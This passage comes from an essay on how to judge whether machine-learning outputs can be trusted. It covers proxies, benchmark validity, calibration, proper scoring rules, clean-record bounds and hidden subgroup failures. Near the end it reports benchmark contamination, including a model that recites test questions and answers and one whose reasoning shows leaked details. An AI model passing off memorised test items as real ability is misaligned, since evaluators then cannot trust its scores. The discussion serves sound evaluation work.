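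Ratti and Zuchowski want developers of machine learning systems to assemble a similar package of information, which they call a *learning ensemble*. One part describes the conditions under which the system works, including who may use it, on what hardware, and where the data came from. Another reports its performance by subgroup and explains the choice of measures. A third describes the system's function, distinguishing what it does from what people want to achieve with it, much as turning a screw differs from hanging a picture. Some of this information gives a positive reason to expect good outputs, and some only shows that the developers have avoided a known way of failing.

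Two of their cases show the purpose of the package. One team reported that a model could identify cancers from traces of microbes in tumour samples with 95% to 100% accuracy. A later study invalidated the result. The team had mistaken human DNA for microbial DNA, partly because databases of microbial genomes contain mislabelled human sequences. A reader who asked about the data could have suspected the problem, because this contamination was well known and some of the supposed microbes had never been found in humans. In the other case, a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as having a low risk of death. Its predictions were accurate because hospitals treat such patients aggressively, but using those predictions to decide who needs that treatment would have been dangerous.

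Ratti and Zuchowski also distinguish a system's reliability in the setting where developers built and tested it from its reliability in a new one. They say computational reliabilism doesn't draw this distinction but is compatible with their account.

Ratti and Zuchowski find that the analogy with medicine has two limits. First, it can't predict that trials will work for AI. Something opaque, associative and short on theory won't necessarily be testable, and we learned that drugs are from experience. The analogy can only suggest a way of working, as the physicist George Gamow did for biologists in the 1950s when he treated the relation between DNA and proteins as a code to crack. Second, medicine's procedures have to be adapted for AI, so Ratti and Zuchowski replace its headings of treatment, population and outcome with their own.

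*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reports another objection to London. Researchers often claim that the effects found in a drug trial will hold in ordinary practice, but a machine learning model can perform much worse at another hospital in the same city. This is a good reason to repeat the final stage of testing at each new site, but it doesn't seem to count against staged testing itself. A bigger problem is that Ratti and Zuchowski give no rule for weighing a weakness in one part of the package against strengths in the others.

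### Who assesses the system, and for whom

A small town can't assemble a package like this. It has no statistician, and the firm may not want to hand over its records. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that people subject to automated decisions can't reasonably evaluate a model's reliability themselves either, so developers and the authorities that use the model have to show that it is reliable.

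Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, revise computational reliabilism with this in mind. They argue that reliability belongs to the user and the system together, because what needs justifying is a person's belief. Suppose a robot's screen shows "door, 100%". A newcomer will be certain there is a door, while someone who knows the software's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore lead to a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable one in another. The officer who read a daily average as a peak was in the newcomer's position. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes counting the way people and AI complement each other as a further indicator of reliability.

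Schmidt and Blatt also object that computational reliabilism doesn't specify how often a process must be right to count as reliable. They think that when the moral stakes are higher, the process must be right more often and the person assessing the system owes a more thorough justification. They base this on pragmatic encroachment, but the threshold formula leads to much the same practical advice without it.

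Schmidt and Blatt's main example is a rescue robot that maps radiation for police officers, who might use it to search a suspected bomb laboratory. The map covers only radiation from solid objects, and gamma rays can mask alpha and beta rays. An officer who doesn't know this could walk into a contaminated room. She can't examine code that may come from hundreds of developers, so Schmidt and Blatt assign that work to *certifiers*, institutions that test systems against recognised standards. They say certifiers should examine both the map and how officers learn to use it. Certifiers also need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, a document that lists the main components, the design choices, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. Some transparency is therefore still necessary, but only a few experts have to deal with it.

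The officer then relies on the certifier, and could ask what justifies that reliance. Schmidt and Blatt answer that experts and the public constantly scrutinize certifiers, at least in liberal democracies where critics can speak freely. That is a reasonable answer for an established certifier, but a new one hasn't yet faced much scrutiny.

### Checking the output itself

The officer can avoid many of these difficulties if she can check the output. As Duede notes, opacity stops mattering when someone can verify the output independently. If a program returns two numbers that should multiply to a third, anyone with a calculator can check them, regardless of how the program found them or how often it has been wrong. Proof checkers can similarly verify mathematical proofs. A check can also catch the rare absurd error that a good track record doesn't rule out.

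Checking takes work, and Durán grants that checking every output would defeat the purpose of using algorithms. Durán would keep it for critical cases, such as a patient whom the system has flagged for drug misuse. In Kathryn's case, her doctors didn't compare the flag with her medical history. But checking only the flags will find patients like Kathryn and never the ones whom the system missed. The officer would make the same mistake if she sent someone to the upstream gauge only when the output was high, because the dangerous errors happen on nights when the output is low.

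Checks most often fail because they aren't independent of what they check. Suppose the model is wrong on 3% of nights and the second model she uses to check it is wrong on 5%. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on 0.15% of nights. But suppose both use the same rain forecast, and a bad forecast makes the second model wrong on half of the nights when the first is wrong. Both are then wrong on 1.5% of nights, ten times as many, and if they err in the same direction, she will see them agree. A person reading the upstream gauge is a much better check, because a bad rain forecast doesn't affect the gauge.

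### Which ground suits which situation

The officer's earlier calculation showed that a quick check is worth making even on a model with a good record, so checking should come first whenever there is time for it. She can usually reach the upstream gauge in twenty minutes.

When the road is under water or the flood is coming too fast for her to check the model's output, she has to rely on its track record. A track record suits decisions that recur often under similar conditions and whose outcomes soon become known. She can build one by comparing each morning's gauge reading with the previous night's output and writing down the result. If the town has only just bought the model, she has to use a record from other rivers, and the indicators and a certifier's report help her judge how far to believe it.

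Understanding matters most when the other two grounds are missing. Suppose a fire burns the forest above the town, and the council asks how high the river could rise over the next thirty years. Nobody can check the answer in time, and the model's track record dates from before the fire, when the valley was forested. Explaining the river model won't help much, for the reason Oh and Jin give. The council needs to understand the river, so a hydrologist with a cruder model, whose assumptions others can read and dispute, may be the better source.

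Some decisions require reasons even when the system's track record is excellent. Smart, James and colleagues (2020) argue in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* that in some high-stakes settings reliability doesn't provide the moral justification a decision needs. If the town used a model to decide whose house to demolish for a flood wall, the owner could fairly ask why hers was chosen, and learning that the model was right 99% of the time wouldn't explain that to her.

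## Checking that the output stands for the thing in question

A good track record shows that outputs matched whatever the evaluator compared them with, which may not be what the user cares about. Suppose the flood officer wants to know which households can't leave the street without help. The firm sells her a second model that gives each address a "need score", and it trained this model on records of who phoned for help in past floods. She can trace the score through four stages:

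- Target: households that can't get out unaided.
- Label (the recorded answer for each training case): whether the household phoned for help.
- Training objective (the quantity that training makes as small as possible): the average squared error in predicting calls.
- Output: a number from 0 to 100, under the heading "need".

At each stage she asks whether one quantity could change while the next stayed the same. A deaf man who lives alone may need help and never phone, so calls are a doubtful *proxy* for need, meaning a quantity measured in place of the one people are interested in. The training objective averages over every address, so the model can do badly on a few unusual households without much effect on the average. Squared error also pushes a model towards predicting an average, which may not be a possible outcome. Finally, the firm has labelled the model's prediction of calls "need".

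More testing against phone calls won't expose the problem, because a deaf man who got a low score and didn't phone counts as a correct prediction. Someone has to measure need another way, perhaps by knocking on doors, and compare the results with the scores. Mathematicians face a similar risk when a proof checker verifies a formal statement that isn't quite the theorem they meant.

### Cost in place of need

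The best-known case of this kind is a health-risk score that US hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied the score at a large academic hospital. The software automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk as candidates for the programme and prompted doctors to consider those above the 55th.

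The hospitals wanted to find the patients who would benefit most, and they assumed that these were the patients with the greatest need. The developer then used cost as a proxy for need, training the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year.

Obermeyer's team tested the second replacement by comparing Black and White patients who had the same score. They had the algorithm's inputs and outputs and knew what it was trained to predict, information outside researchers rarely have. They also had later health records and insurance claims for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

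The score predicted costs accurately for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

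The two findings fit together because hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including poverty-related barriers to care and poorer trust and communication between Black patients and their doctors. Leaving race out of the algorithm's inputs couldn't help, because the spending gap was already in the label.

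To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained new models in the same way on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The model trained on chronic conditions was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on cost. A separate simulation removed the health gap at the 97th percentile of risk by replacing healthier White patients above the line with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the line from 17.7% to 46.5%.

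Doctors corrected very little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have raised the share to 26.9%. A hospital that relies on its staff to catch a bad proxy should probably check whether they do.

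There were reasons to choose cost as the label. One aim of the programme was to save money, and an industry review of the ten most widely used algorithms also judged them by how well they predicted cost. A hospital that wanted to forecast its budget could have used the score unchanged. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a condition enters the record only after someone diagnoses it, and people who get less care may look healthier than they are. It is therefore useful to compare the score with several measures that have different faults, as the study did when it added blood tests and blood pressure readings.

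### Construct validity

Psychologists have long faced the same difficulty in testing intelligence, because nobody can measure it directly. They ask whether a test has *construct validity*, meaning that it captures the concept it is meant to measure. A test can leave out part of the concept, or something irrelevant can affect its results. The health-risk score had both faults as a measure of need, because it missed untreated illness and picked up differences in access to care.

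Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply this idea to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases on which developers score and rank their models. They treat validity as a property of what someone concludes from a score, so the same benchmark can support one conclusion and not another. Their procedure is to state the conclusion, list conditions that would make it follow from the score, gather evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence. They give conditions for five common inferences:

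| Inference | Conclusion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model would score about the same on new cases of the same kind | The test data are independent of the model; the cases are independent draws from one population; there are enough of them |
| Extrapolation | It would do as well on other relevant benchmarks | Performance is stable across related problems and data; the score is informative about other metrics |
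| Conceptualization | The score holds for the task in general | The test problem captures the task; the data represent its categories; the metric reflects success |
| Predictability | Nobody could do better than the best score | The models are diverse and the data plentiful; the data include the relevant factors |
| Decision | People should act on the score in a certain way | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits; it is fair across groups; it has no harmful wider effects |

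The conditions are sufficient but may not all be necessary. Freiesleben and Zezulka use a borrowed comparison in which the argument is like a bridge that can collapse if one span fails, and they recommend looking for the weakest span first.

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. The best error rate on its main test fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and many researchers took this as progress in image classification generally. When another team rebuilt the test set using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse, although their ranking hardly changed. Each image also had only one label, though roughly a fifth could reasonably have had more. To compensate, the test accepted any set of five guesses that included the label, so "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" got full marks for a photo of a miniature schnauzer. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude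 that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better, but not claims about how often a model will be wrong elsewhere. ImageNet results are therefore much more useful to a developer choosing between designs than to a buyer who needs an error rate to compare with a threshold.

The Fragile Families Challenge raised the opposite worry, that people might conclude too much from a low score. In 2017 researchers invited teams to predict how 15-year-olds were doing, using survey data that covered their lives since birth. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best of 160 submissions scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for layoffs. These scores could reflect limits of the data rather than show that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. The data covered only 4,242 families, which is few for 12,942 variables. Later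 interviews with 40 of the families also found causes that the survey had missed, such as one child's strong network of support outside her immediate family. A different study of people in their forties scored 0.53 for hourly wages on the same scale. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept the narrower conclusion that predictions from the data usually available will probably be poor, especially for young and marginalized people.

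An energy company might use WeatherBench, a benchmark for global weather forecasts, to choose a model for predicting wind and sunshine, so that it knows how much backup power to arrange. Even if the scores are accurate, the top model is the right choice only if the metric reflects what forecast errors cost the company. A model with a slightly larger average error might be better if it rarely misses a sudden drop in wind.

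### A diagnosis score and the clinic

In October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a system that works through a medical case by asking questions and ordering tests before it settles on a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results. Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026) describes how the system simulates a panel of clinical experts. Park's (박) *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than doctors", 2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians using textbooks and web search and 22% for physicians without them. On a set of US emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

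If the 304 cases were independent draws, the system's score on them would estimate its score on new cases of this kind to within about four percentage points either way, so luck can't explain the lead. Whether the model saw the cases in training needs more checking, because the journal publishes its cases and developers train language models on published text. A buyer should ask how the system did on cases that appeared after its training ended.

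The emergency cases give some evidence that the system's results extrapolate. The system did almost as well on them, although its lead over the physicians shrank from 47 points to 33 because the physicians did much better.

Generalising from these cases to diagnosis as a whole is harder, because the journal prints unusually difficult cases that somebody eventually solved. When Microsoft published an earlier version of the results in 2025, The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asked whether the system was "finding zebras, not recognising horses" (zebras are rare diseases in medical slang). In a clinic, it also matters how often a system diagnoses a rare disease in patients who don't have it. Suppose one in 1,000 patients with a certain complaint has a rare disease, and a system names the disease in 83% of those who have it and 2% of those who don't.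 For every 1,000 patients, it will name the disease correctly about 0.8 times and wrongly about 20 times, so only about 4% of its diagnoses of that disease will be right. Nobody can estimate the 2% from a set of cases in which every patient has something rare. The emergency cases are probably a better guide, but they too may leave out people whom doctors quickly send home.

Whether to use the system also depends on who would otherwise make the diagnosis. The physicians in the study were generalists, and Park cites TechCrunch's point that hospitals usually give such hard cases to specialists or teams. The comparison is fairer for a town with one family doctor than for a university hospital. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation didn't show how patients would fare. A correct diagnosis may arrive too late to change the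 treatment, and a real patient may forget a symptom that the written case includes. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which should help with both problems.

The results already give a generalist with a puzzling patient and no specialist to call good reason to ask the system for possible diagnoses, because it diagnoses hard cases correctly far more often than generalists do and she can order tests to check its suggestions. They don't yet justify letting it decide which patients can go home, since that depends mostly on how it handles people who have nothing seriously wrong.

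### Whether good predictions show that a system represents its target

Even if a label stands for its target perfectly, an accurate model may not work the way the target does, as Oh and Jin pointed out. Can predictive success ever show that it does?

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding the world through an opaque model is *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's complexity. Dermatologists already know that the appearance of a mole is related to melanoma, so a network that classifies photographs of moles has a well-supported link to skin cancer. The criminal-faces network had no such link to criminality. On this view, the evidence for the link has to come from outside the model.

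Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, consider whether success could itself be evidence. They start from a well-known argument in the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of scientific predictions would be a miracle if the theories behind them weren't at least approximately true. For a single theory this argument commits the *base rate fallacy*. False theories may rarely succeed, but if true theories are rare enough, most successful theories will still be false. A better version uses the share of all theories in a field that succeed, and Rowbottom and colleagues adapt it to AI systems. Let *A* mean that a system accurately represents its target and *S* that it predicts successfully. Then

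P(*A*) = [P(*S*) − P(*S* | not *A*)] ÷ [P(*S* | *A*) − P(*S* | not *A*)]

In their illustration, accurate theories succeed 90% of the time, inaccurate ones succeed 10% of the time, and 30% of all theories succeed. The formula gives a 25% chance that a theory is accurate before anyone knows whether it succeeds. If the theory succeeds, Bayes' rule raises that chance to 0.9 × 0.25 ÷ 0.3 = 75%.

Rowbottom and colleagues' main example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. The system produces an initial hypothesis about the shape and then refines it repeatedly. In an international contest, its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, about the width of an atom, while the runner-up's was 2.8. Rowbottom and colleagues think the system would be very unlikely to do so well if it systematically misrepresented proteins, for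 example by breaking the rules of geometry. They also answer the objection that software can't represent anything because it has no intentions. Many philosophers and psychologists explain representation in the brain without reference to intentions, and the same explanations could apply to a neural network.

They claim only that the two arguments are either both sound or both unsound. The AI version depends heavily on the assumption that inaccurate systems rarely succeed. If they succeeded 25% of the time, and the other two figures stayed the same, the chance that a successful system is accurate would drop from 75% to 23%.

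Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, give a reason to worry about that assumption. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. They reasoned that a model that had learned Newton's mechanics should pick this up from a few examples, but it did badly. They also searched for formulas that would fit its force predictions on five samples of solar systems, and found a different nonsensical law each time. One depended on the mass of a single body and not on distance. The same search found Newton's law every time for a comparison model that was given the true masses, velocities and relative positions.

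Tests on the board game Othello suggest an explanation. A model that had learned to predict legal moves was further trained to reconstruct the board position. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one, so the model had learned enough about the board for its original task.

A defender of Rowbottom and colleagues could reply that their argument concerns only the target of the system's task. The orbit model's task was to predict positions, so perhaps it represented orbits accurately and forces were never part of its target. This reply saves the argument but makes its conclusion much weaker, because a user who learns that the system accurately represents whatever it needs for its predictions learns little more than that the predictions are good.

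In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) respond to Vafa's team. They trace part of the failure to the original model's inputs, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate bins without indicating which bins were neighbours. They gave new models continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. Then they varied how many past positions a model could use and checked which quantities they could read from its internal values with a linear formula.

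| Past positions available | Fit for the shape of the ellipse (R²) | Fit for the force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

Given 100 past positions, the model used a method rather like Kepler's, which described orbits as ellipses without explaining them. Given two, it computed something very close to Newton's force. This shows that a transformer can learn the force, but the setup partly builds in the result, because over a short time step, two past positions and the next one determine a planet's acceleration, and force is proportional to acceleration. The method also requires researchers to know in advance which quantity to look for. Finding that quantity inside a network doesn't show that the network would use it on a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues tested.

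The model with 100 positions, which fitted ellipses, predicted better than the force-based model, so a user choosing by accuracy would have picked it. That would be the right choice for predicting more orbits of the same kind. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based model would do better on cases unlike those in the training data, but they didn't test this.

Predictive success is decent evidence that a system has learned what its training task required. That is enough for forecasting tomorrow's river level. But if a council asks how high the river would rise after it removes a weir, the model's record of predicting levels with the weir in place is weak evidence that its answer is right. A better test would be to find a river where a weir was removed, give the model only the data from before the removal, and compare its outputs with the levels measured afterward.

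## Measuring how closely the outputs match the target

Suppose the firm's peak model does estimate the right quantity, the highest hourly level at the town gauge. The flood officer can then measure its fidelity by comparing its past outputs with *reference data*, the record she takes as the truth, which here is the gauge's log. Each night's error is the output minus the recorded level, so a negative error means the output was too low.

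### Errors in centimetres

The *mean error* is the average of the errors with their signs. It shows whether a model tends to be too high or too low, but errors in opposite directions cancel. To get the *root mean squared error* (RMSE), she squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root. Nothing cancels, and large errors count for more. Here are three invented models over five nights of heavy rain:

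| Model | Errors (cm) | Mean error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always low | −20, −22, −18, −20, −20 | −20 | 20 |
| Scattered | +20, −20, +25, −25, 0 | 0 | 20 |
| One big miss | 0, 0, 0, 0, −45 | −9 | 20 |

The three models are equally good by RMSE, but the always-low model is easy to fix. Adding 20 centimetres to every output would leave errors of at most two centimetres if the offset lasts, though five nights are too few to establish that it will. The scattered model can't be fixed this way, but its outputs were never more than 30 centimetres too low, which is her limit. The model with one big miss broke that limit, so she should also count how often each model breaks it.

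### Probabilities and calibration

Some systems output a probability instead of a level. Suppose two of them estimate each evening how likely the river is to top its bank. The *Brier score* is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the probability and *y* is 1 if the river floods and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Over ten nights, the results are:

| Nights | What the river did | Cautious system | Squared error per night | Bold system | Squared error per night |
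|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Flooded | 80% | 0.04 | 99% | 0.0001 |
| 1 | Stayed low | 80% | 0.64 | 99% | 0.9801 |
| 4 | Stayed low | 20% | 0.04 | 1% | 0.0001 |
| 1 | Flooded | 20% | 0.64 | 1% | 0.9801 |

Both systems were on the right side of 50% on eight nights out of ten, so they have the same accuracy. Their Brier scores differ:

- Cautious: (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) ÷ 10 = 0.160
- Bold: (8 × 0.0001 + 2 × 0.9801) ÷ 10 = 0.196

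The cautious system does better because of its *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The river flooded on four of the five nights when the cautious system gave an 80% chance of flooding, and on one of the five when it gave a 20% chance. The bold system gave 99% and 1% for the same nights. If the officer needs to be 95% sure that the street will stay dry before she leaves people at home, she will leave them there on all five nights when the bold system outputs 1%, including the night when the river flooded.

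Ten nights are enough to cast serious doubt on the bold system, because if its 99% and 1% forecasts were accurate, it would have only a 0.4% chance of two or more misses. But ten nights are far too few to establish that the cautious system is well calibrated. Even if the river flooded on only 60% of the nights when that system forecast an 80% chance, there would still be a one-in-three chance of seeing at least four floods in five such nights.

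Good calibration isn't enough either. A system that output 50% every night would be perfectly calibrated here, because the river flooded on five of the ten nights, but it would be useless for deciding when to evacuate. Its Brier score would be 0.25.

### Why a proper score resists gaming

Suppose the town pays the firm according to its score, and the firm's forecaster believes that the chance of a flood is 70%. If the score is the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 if she reports 70%, but only 0.30 if she reports 100%, so she will exaggerate. The bold system would even beat the cautious one on this score, by 0.206 to 0.320. *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (2019), which concerns a score used in flu-forecasting contests, calls it *hedging* to report something other than one's real belief to improve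 one's expected score.

With the Brier score, a forecaster who believes *q* and reports *r* expects to lose

*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

She controls only *r*, and the first term is smallest when *r* equals *q*, so she does best by reporting what she believes. A score with this property is *proper*, and it is *strictly proper* if no other report does equally well. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that Brier was looking for a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't "play".

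The protection holds only on average. Even if the cautious system's probabilities were exactly right, the bold system would have about a 38% chance of getting the better Brier score over ten nights, because it scores better whenever at least nine nights turn out as expected. Waghmare and Ziegel also point out that two proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. One alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. When the river floods, an output of 1% is penalized 2.9 times as much as an output of 20% on the logarithmic score, but only 1.5 times as much on the Brier score. An officer who mainly fears confident misses might therefore prefer the logarithmic score.

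### How much a clean record can prove

The firm now reports that on 300 nights of heavy rain its output was never more than 30 centimetres too low. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *f* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

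| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

300 nights without a failure support a claim that the model fails at most 1% of the time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the bounds for 20 and 50 trials in its advice on testing robots.

Small tests can rule out high failure rates. Cisplatin, a cancer drug, is expected to cause permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, calculate that if seven patients also take a protective treatment and none of them loses hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 31%. But they warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because no one was harmed in a small trial.

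Since the care home opened, the officer has needed a 99% chance that the output is good enough. To show this, she would need 300 nights of heavy rain without a failure, which would take fifteen years at twenty such nights a year. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 475 nights. The nights also have to be independent. If the 300 nights were 100 storms of three nights each, and the model got each storm either wholly right or wholly wrong, she would have only 100 trials, and her upper bound on the failure rate would be 3%.

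The claim a clean record supports also depends on what happens after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers tests of whether an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps, could complete a dangerous task. In its example, the task has four steps, and the agent fails all ten tests of each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts at a step. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports the same claim for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that each step is no easier in real use than in the test, which the test can't confirm.

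### Averages that hide a failure

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The model scored 0.87 out of 1 on the same ranking measure as the criminal-faces network. A radiologist reviewed the cases it missed and noticed that many of those patients had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The model scored 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without, who were the ones in danger because they were untreated. The overall score mostly reflected the patients with a drain, because they made up 80% of the collapsed-lung cases in the test.

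Average accuracy can mislead a buyer choosing between models. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) reports how five models that take in images and text answered 6,048 yes-or-no questions about X-rays. MedGemma was the most accurate overall, at 70%, and Lingshu came second at 62%. But MedGemma found only 38% of the 432 collapsed lungs, while Lingshu found 67%. Two other models found none. One of those two averaged 97.6% confidence in its answers about collapsed lungs, though only half of those answers were right.

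The labels in that test came from written reports, so Kale and Bajwa repeated it on images in which radiologists had outlined the collapsed lung. The same two models again found none of the 432 cases. Lingshu found 86% and MedGemma 47%, but Lingshu also raised false alarms on 25% of the healthy images, compared with 5% for MedGemma.

The two models that found nothing had overall accuracies of 53% and 52%, barely better than guessing. Their failure was visible in overall accuracy because exactly half of the test answers were "yes". But in a clinic where two patients in 100 have a collapsed lung, a model that always answers "no" is right 98% of the time.

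The choice of groups also affects how even a model's accuracy appears. *Predicting the onset of internalizing disorders in early adolescence using deep learning* reports that a model predicted children's somatic problems (physical complaints linked to distress) with 83% to 86% accuracy in every racial group, but its accuracy ranged from 60.0% to 91.3% across family income groups.

*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) warns that a subgroup of thirty people can't support a strong claim in either direction. By the 3/*n* rule, even thirty trials without a failure leave room for a failure rate of almost 10%. If someone checks forty groups, about two will look bad at the 5% level by chance alone, so those groups should be tested again on new cases. Differences between groups can also come from the mix of patients. *Paradoxical inflation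 of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* describes a model of opioid use after surgery that seemed to work much better for Black patients than for White patients. The gap shrank when the researchers compared patients with similar characteristics.

### The reference data as a model

A river gauge's log is an instrument's record of the river, and people may have corrected it or filled its gaps. *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose* (Bokulich and Parker, 2021) treats data as representations, like models, and extends Parker's idea of adequacy for purpose to them. For example, wind carries some rain past a rain gauge, so a reading of 35 millimetres may be too low, but it is still good enough to conclude that more than 10 millimetres fell. If a year of such readings gives the annual rainfall to within 8%, they are adequate for someone who needs it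 to within 10% but not for someone who needs it to within 5%.

Random errors in the reference data usually make a good system look worse. If a model's true RMSE is 12 centimetres and the gauge has unrelated errors with an RMSE of 5 centimetres, the measured RMSE is √(12² + 5²) = 13 centimetres. If 5% of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, a perfect system scores 95%, and one that is right 98% of the time scores about 93%.

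Some reference data have much worse problems. SWE-Bench Pro is a benchmark of 731 public coding tasks that grades a model's code by running hidden tests on it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Software engineers put the figure at 34.1%, and a review by AI agents under a researcher's supervision put it at 27.4%. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15–24% unsolvable. Some hidden tests require details that the instructions never mention, so correct code fails, while others check so little that incomplete code passes. The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks were broken, the broken tasks it passed made up at least 10% of the benchmark, so we can't assume its score is simply too low.

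Errors that the system and the reference data share make the system look more accurate than it is. Suppose the gauge has sunk into the mud and reads 15 centimetres too high, and the firm trained the model on the gauge's log. The model's outputs will also be 15 centimetres too high, so their mean error against the gauge will be zero.

Whether a shared error does harm depends on the purpose. Bokulich and Parker give the example of a scientist who wants to know whether an asteroid struck when the dinosaurs died out. If she dates both events by the same method, a bias of several million years cancels, but either date alone would still be wrong by that much. The gauge's 15-centimetre error cancels if the officer learned from the same sunken gauge which readings go with a flooded street, but not if her figure for the height of the bank comes from a surveyor. In weather forecasting, changing the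 reference data can even reverse the ranking of two models.

Bokulich and Parker therefore recommend recording why people collected a dataset and how they have changed it since. If the firm used a model to fill gaps in the log, the officer would only be comparing one model with another for those nights.

### Leaked tests, repeated tuning and selective reporting

Any public test, including the medical journal's published cases, could have leaked into a model's training data. A high score alone doesn't show whether this happened. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared copies of a model trained on different data. A copy whose training included three passes through six whole benchmarks scored 10.8 points higher on average than one trained only on 15,000 clean examples. But a copy trained on 1.2 million clean examples scored higher still.

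The clearest sign of a leak is that the model recites the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four publicly available models by giving them a few solved examples and a test question, then letting them keep writing after they had answered. One of them, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out other questions from the same test with their answers, including a typing error in the original. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. When the researchers marked every recited item as wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place among the four to last. This correction is harsh because the model could probably have solved some of those items anyway, but it also misses leaked items that the model didn't recite.

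Success on almost impossible tasks is another sign. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible to solve from the instructions. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included details from the software's later release history.

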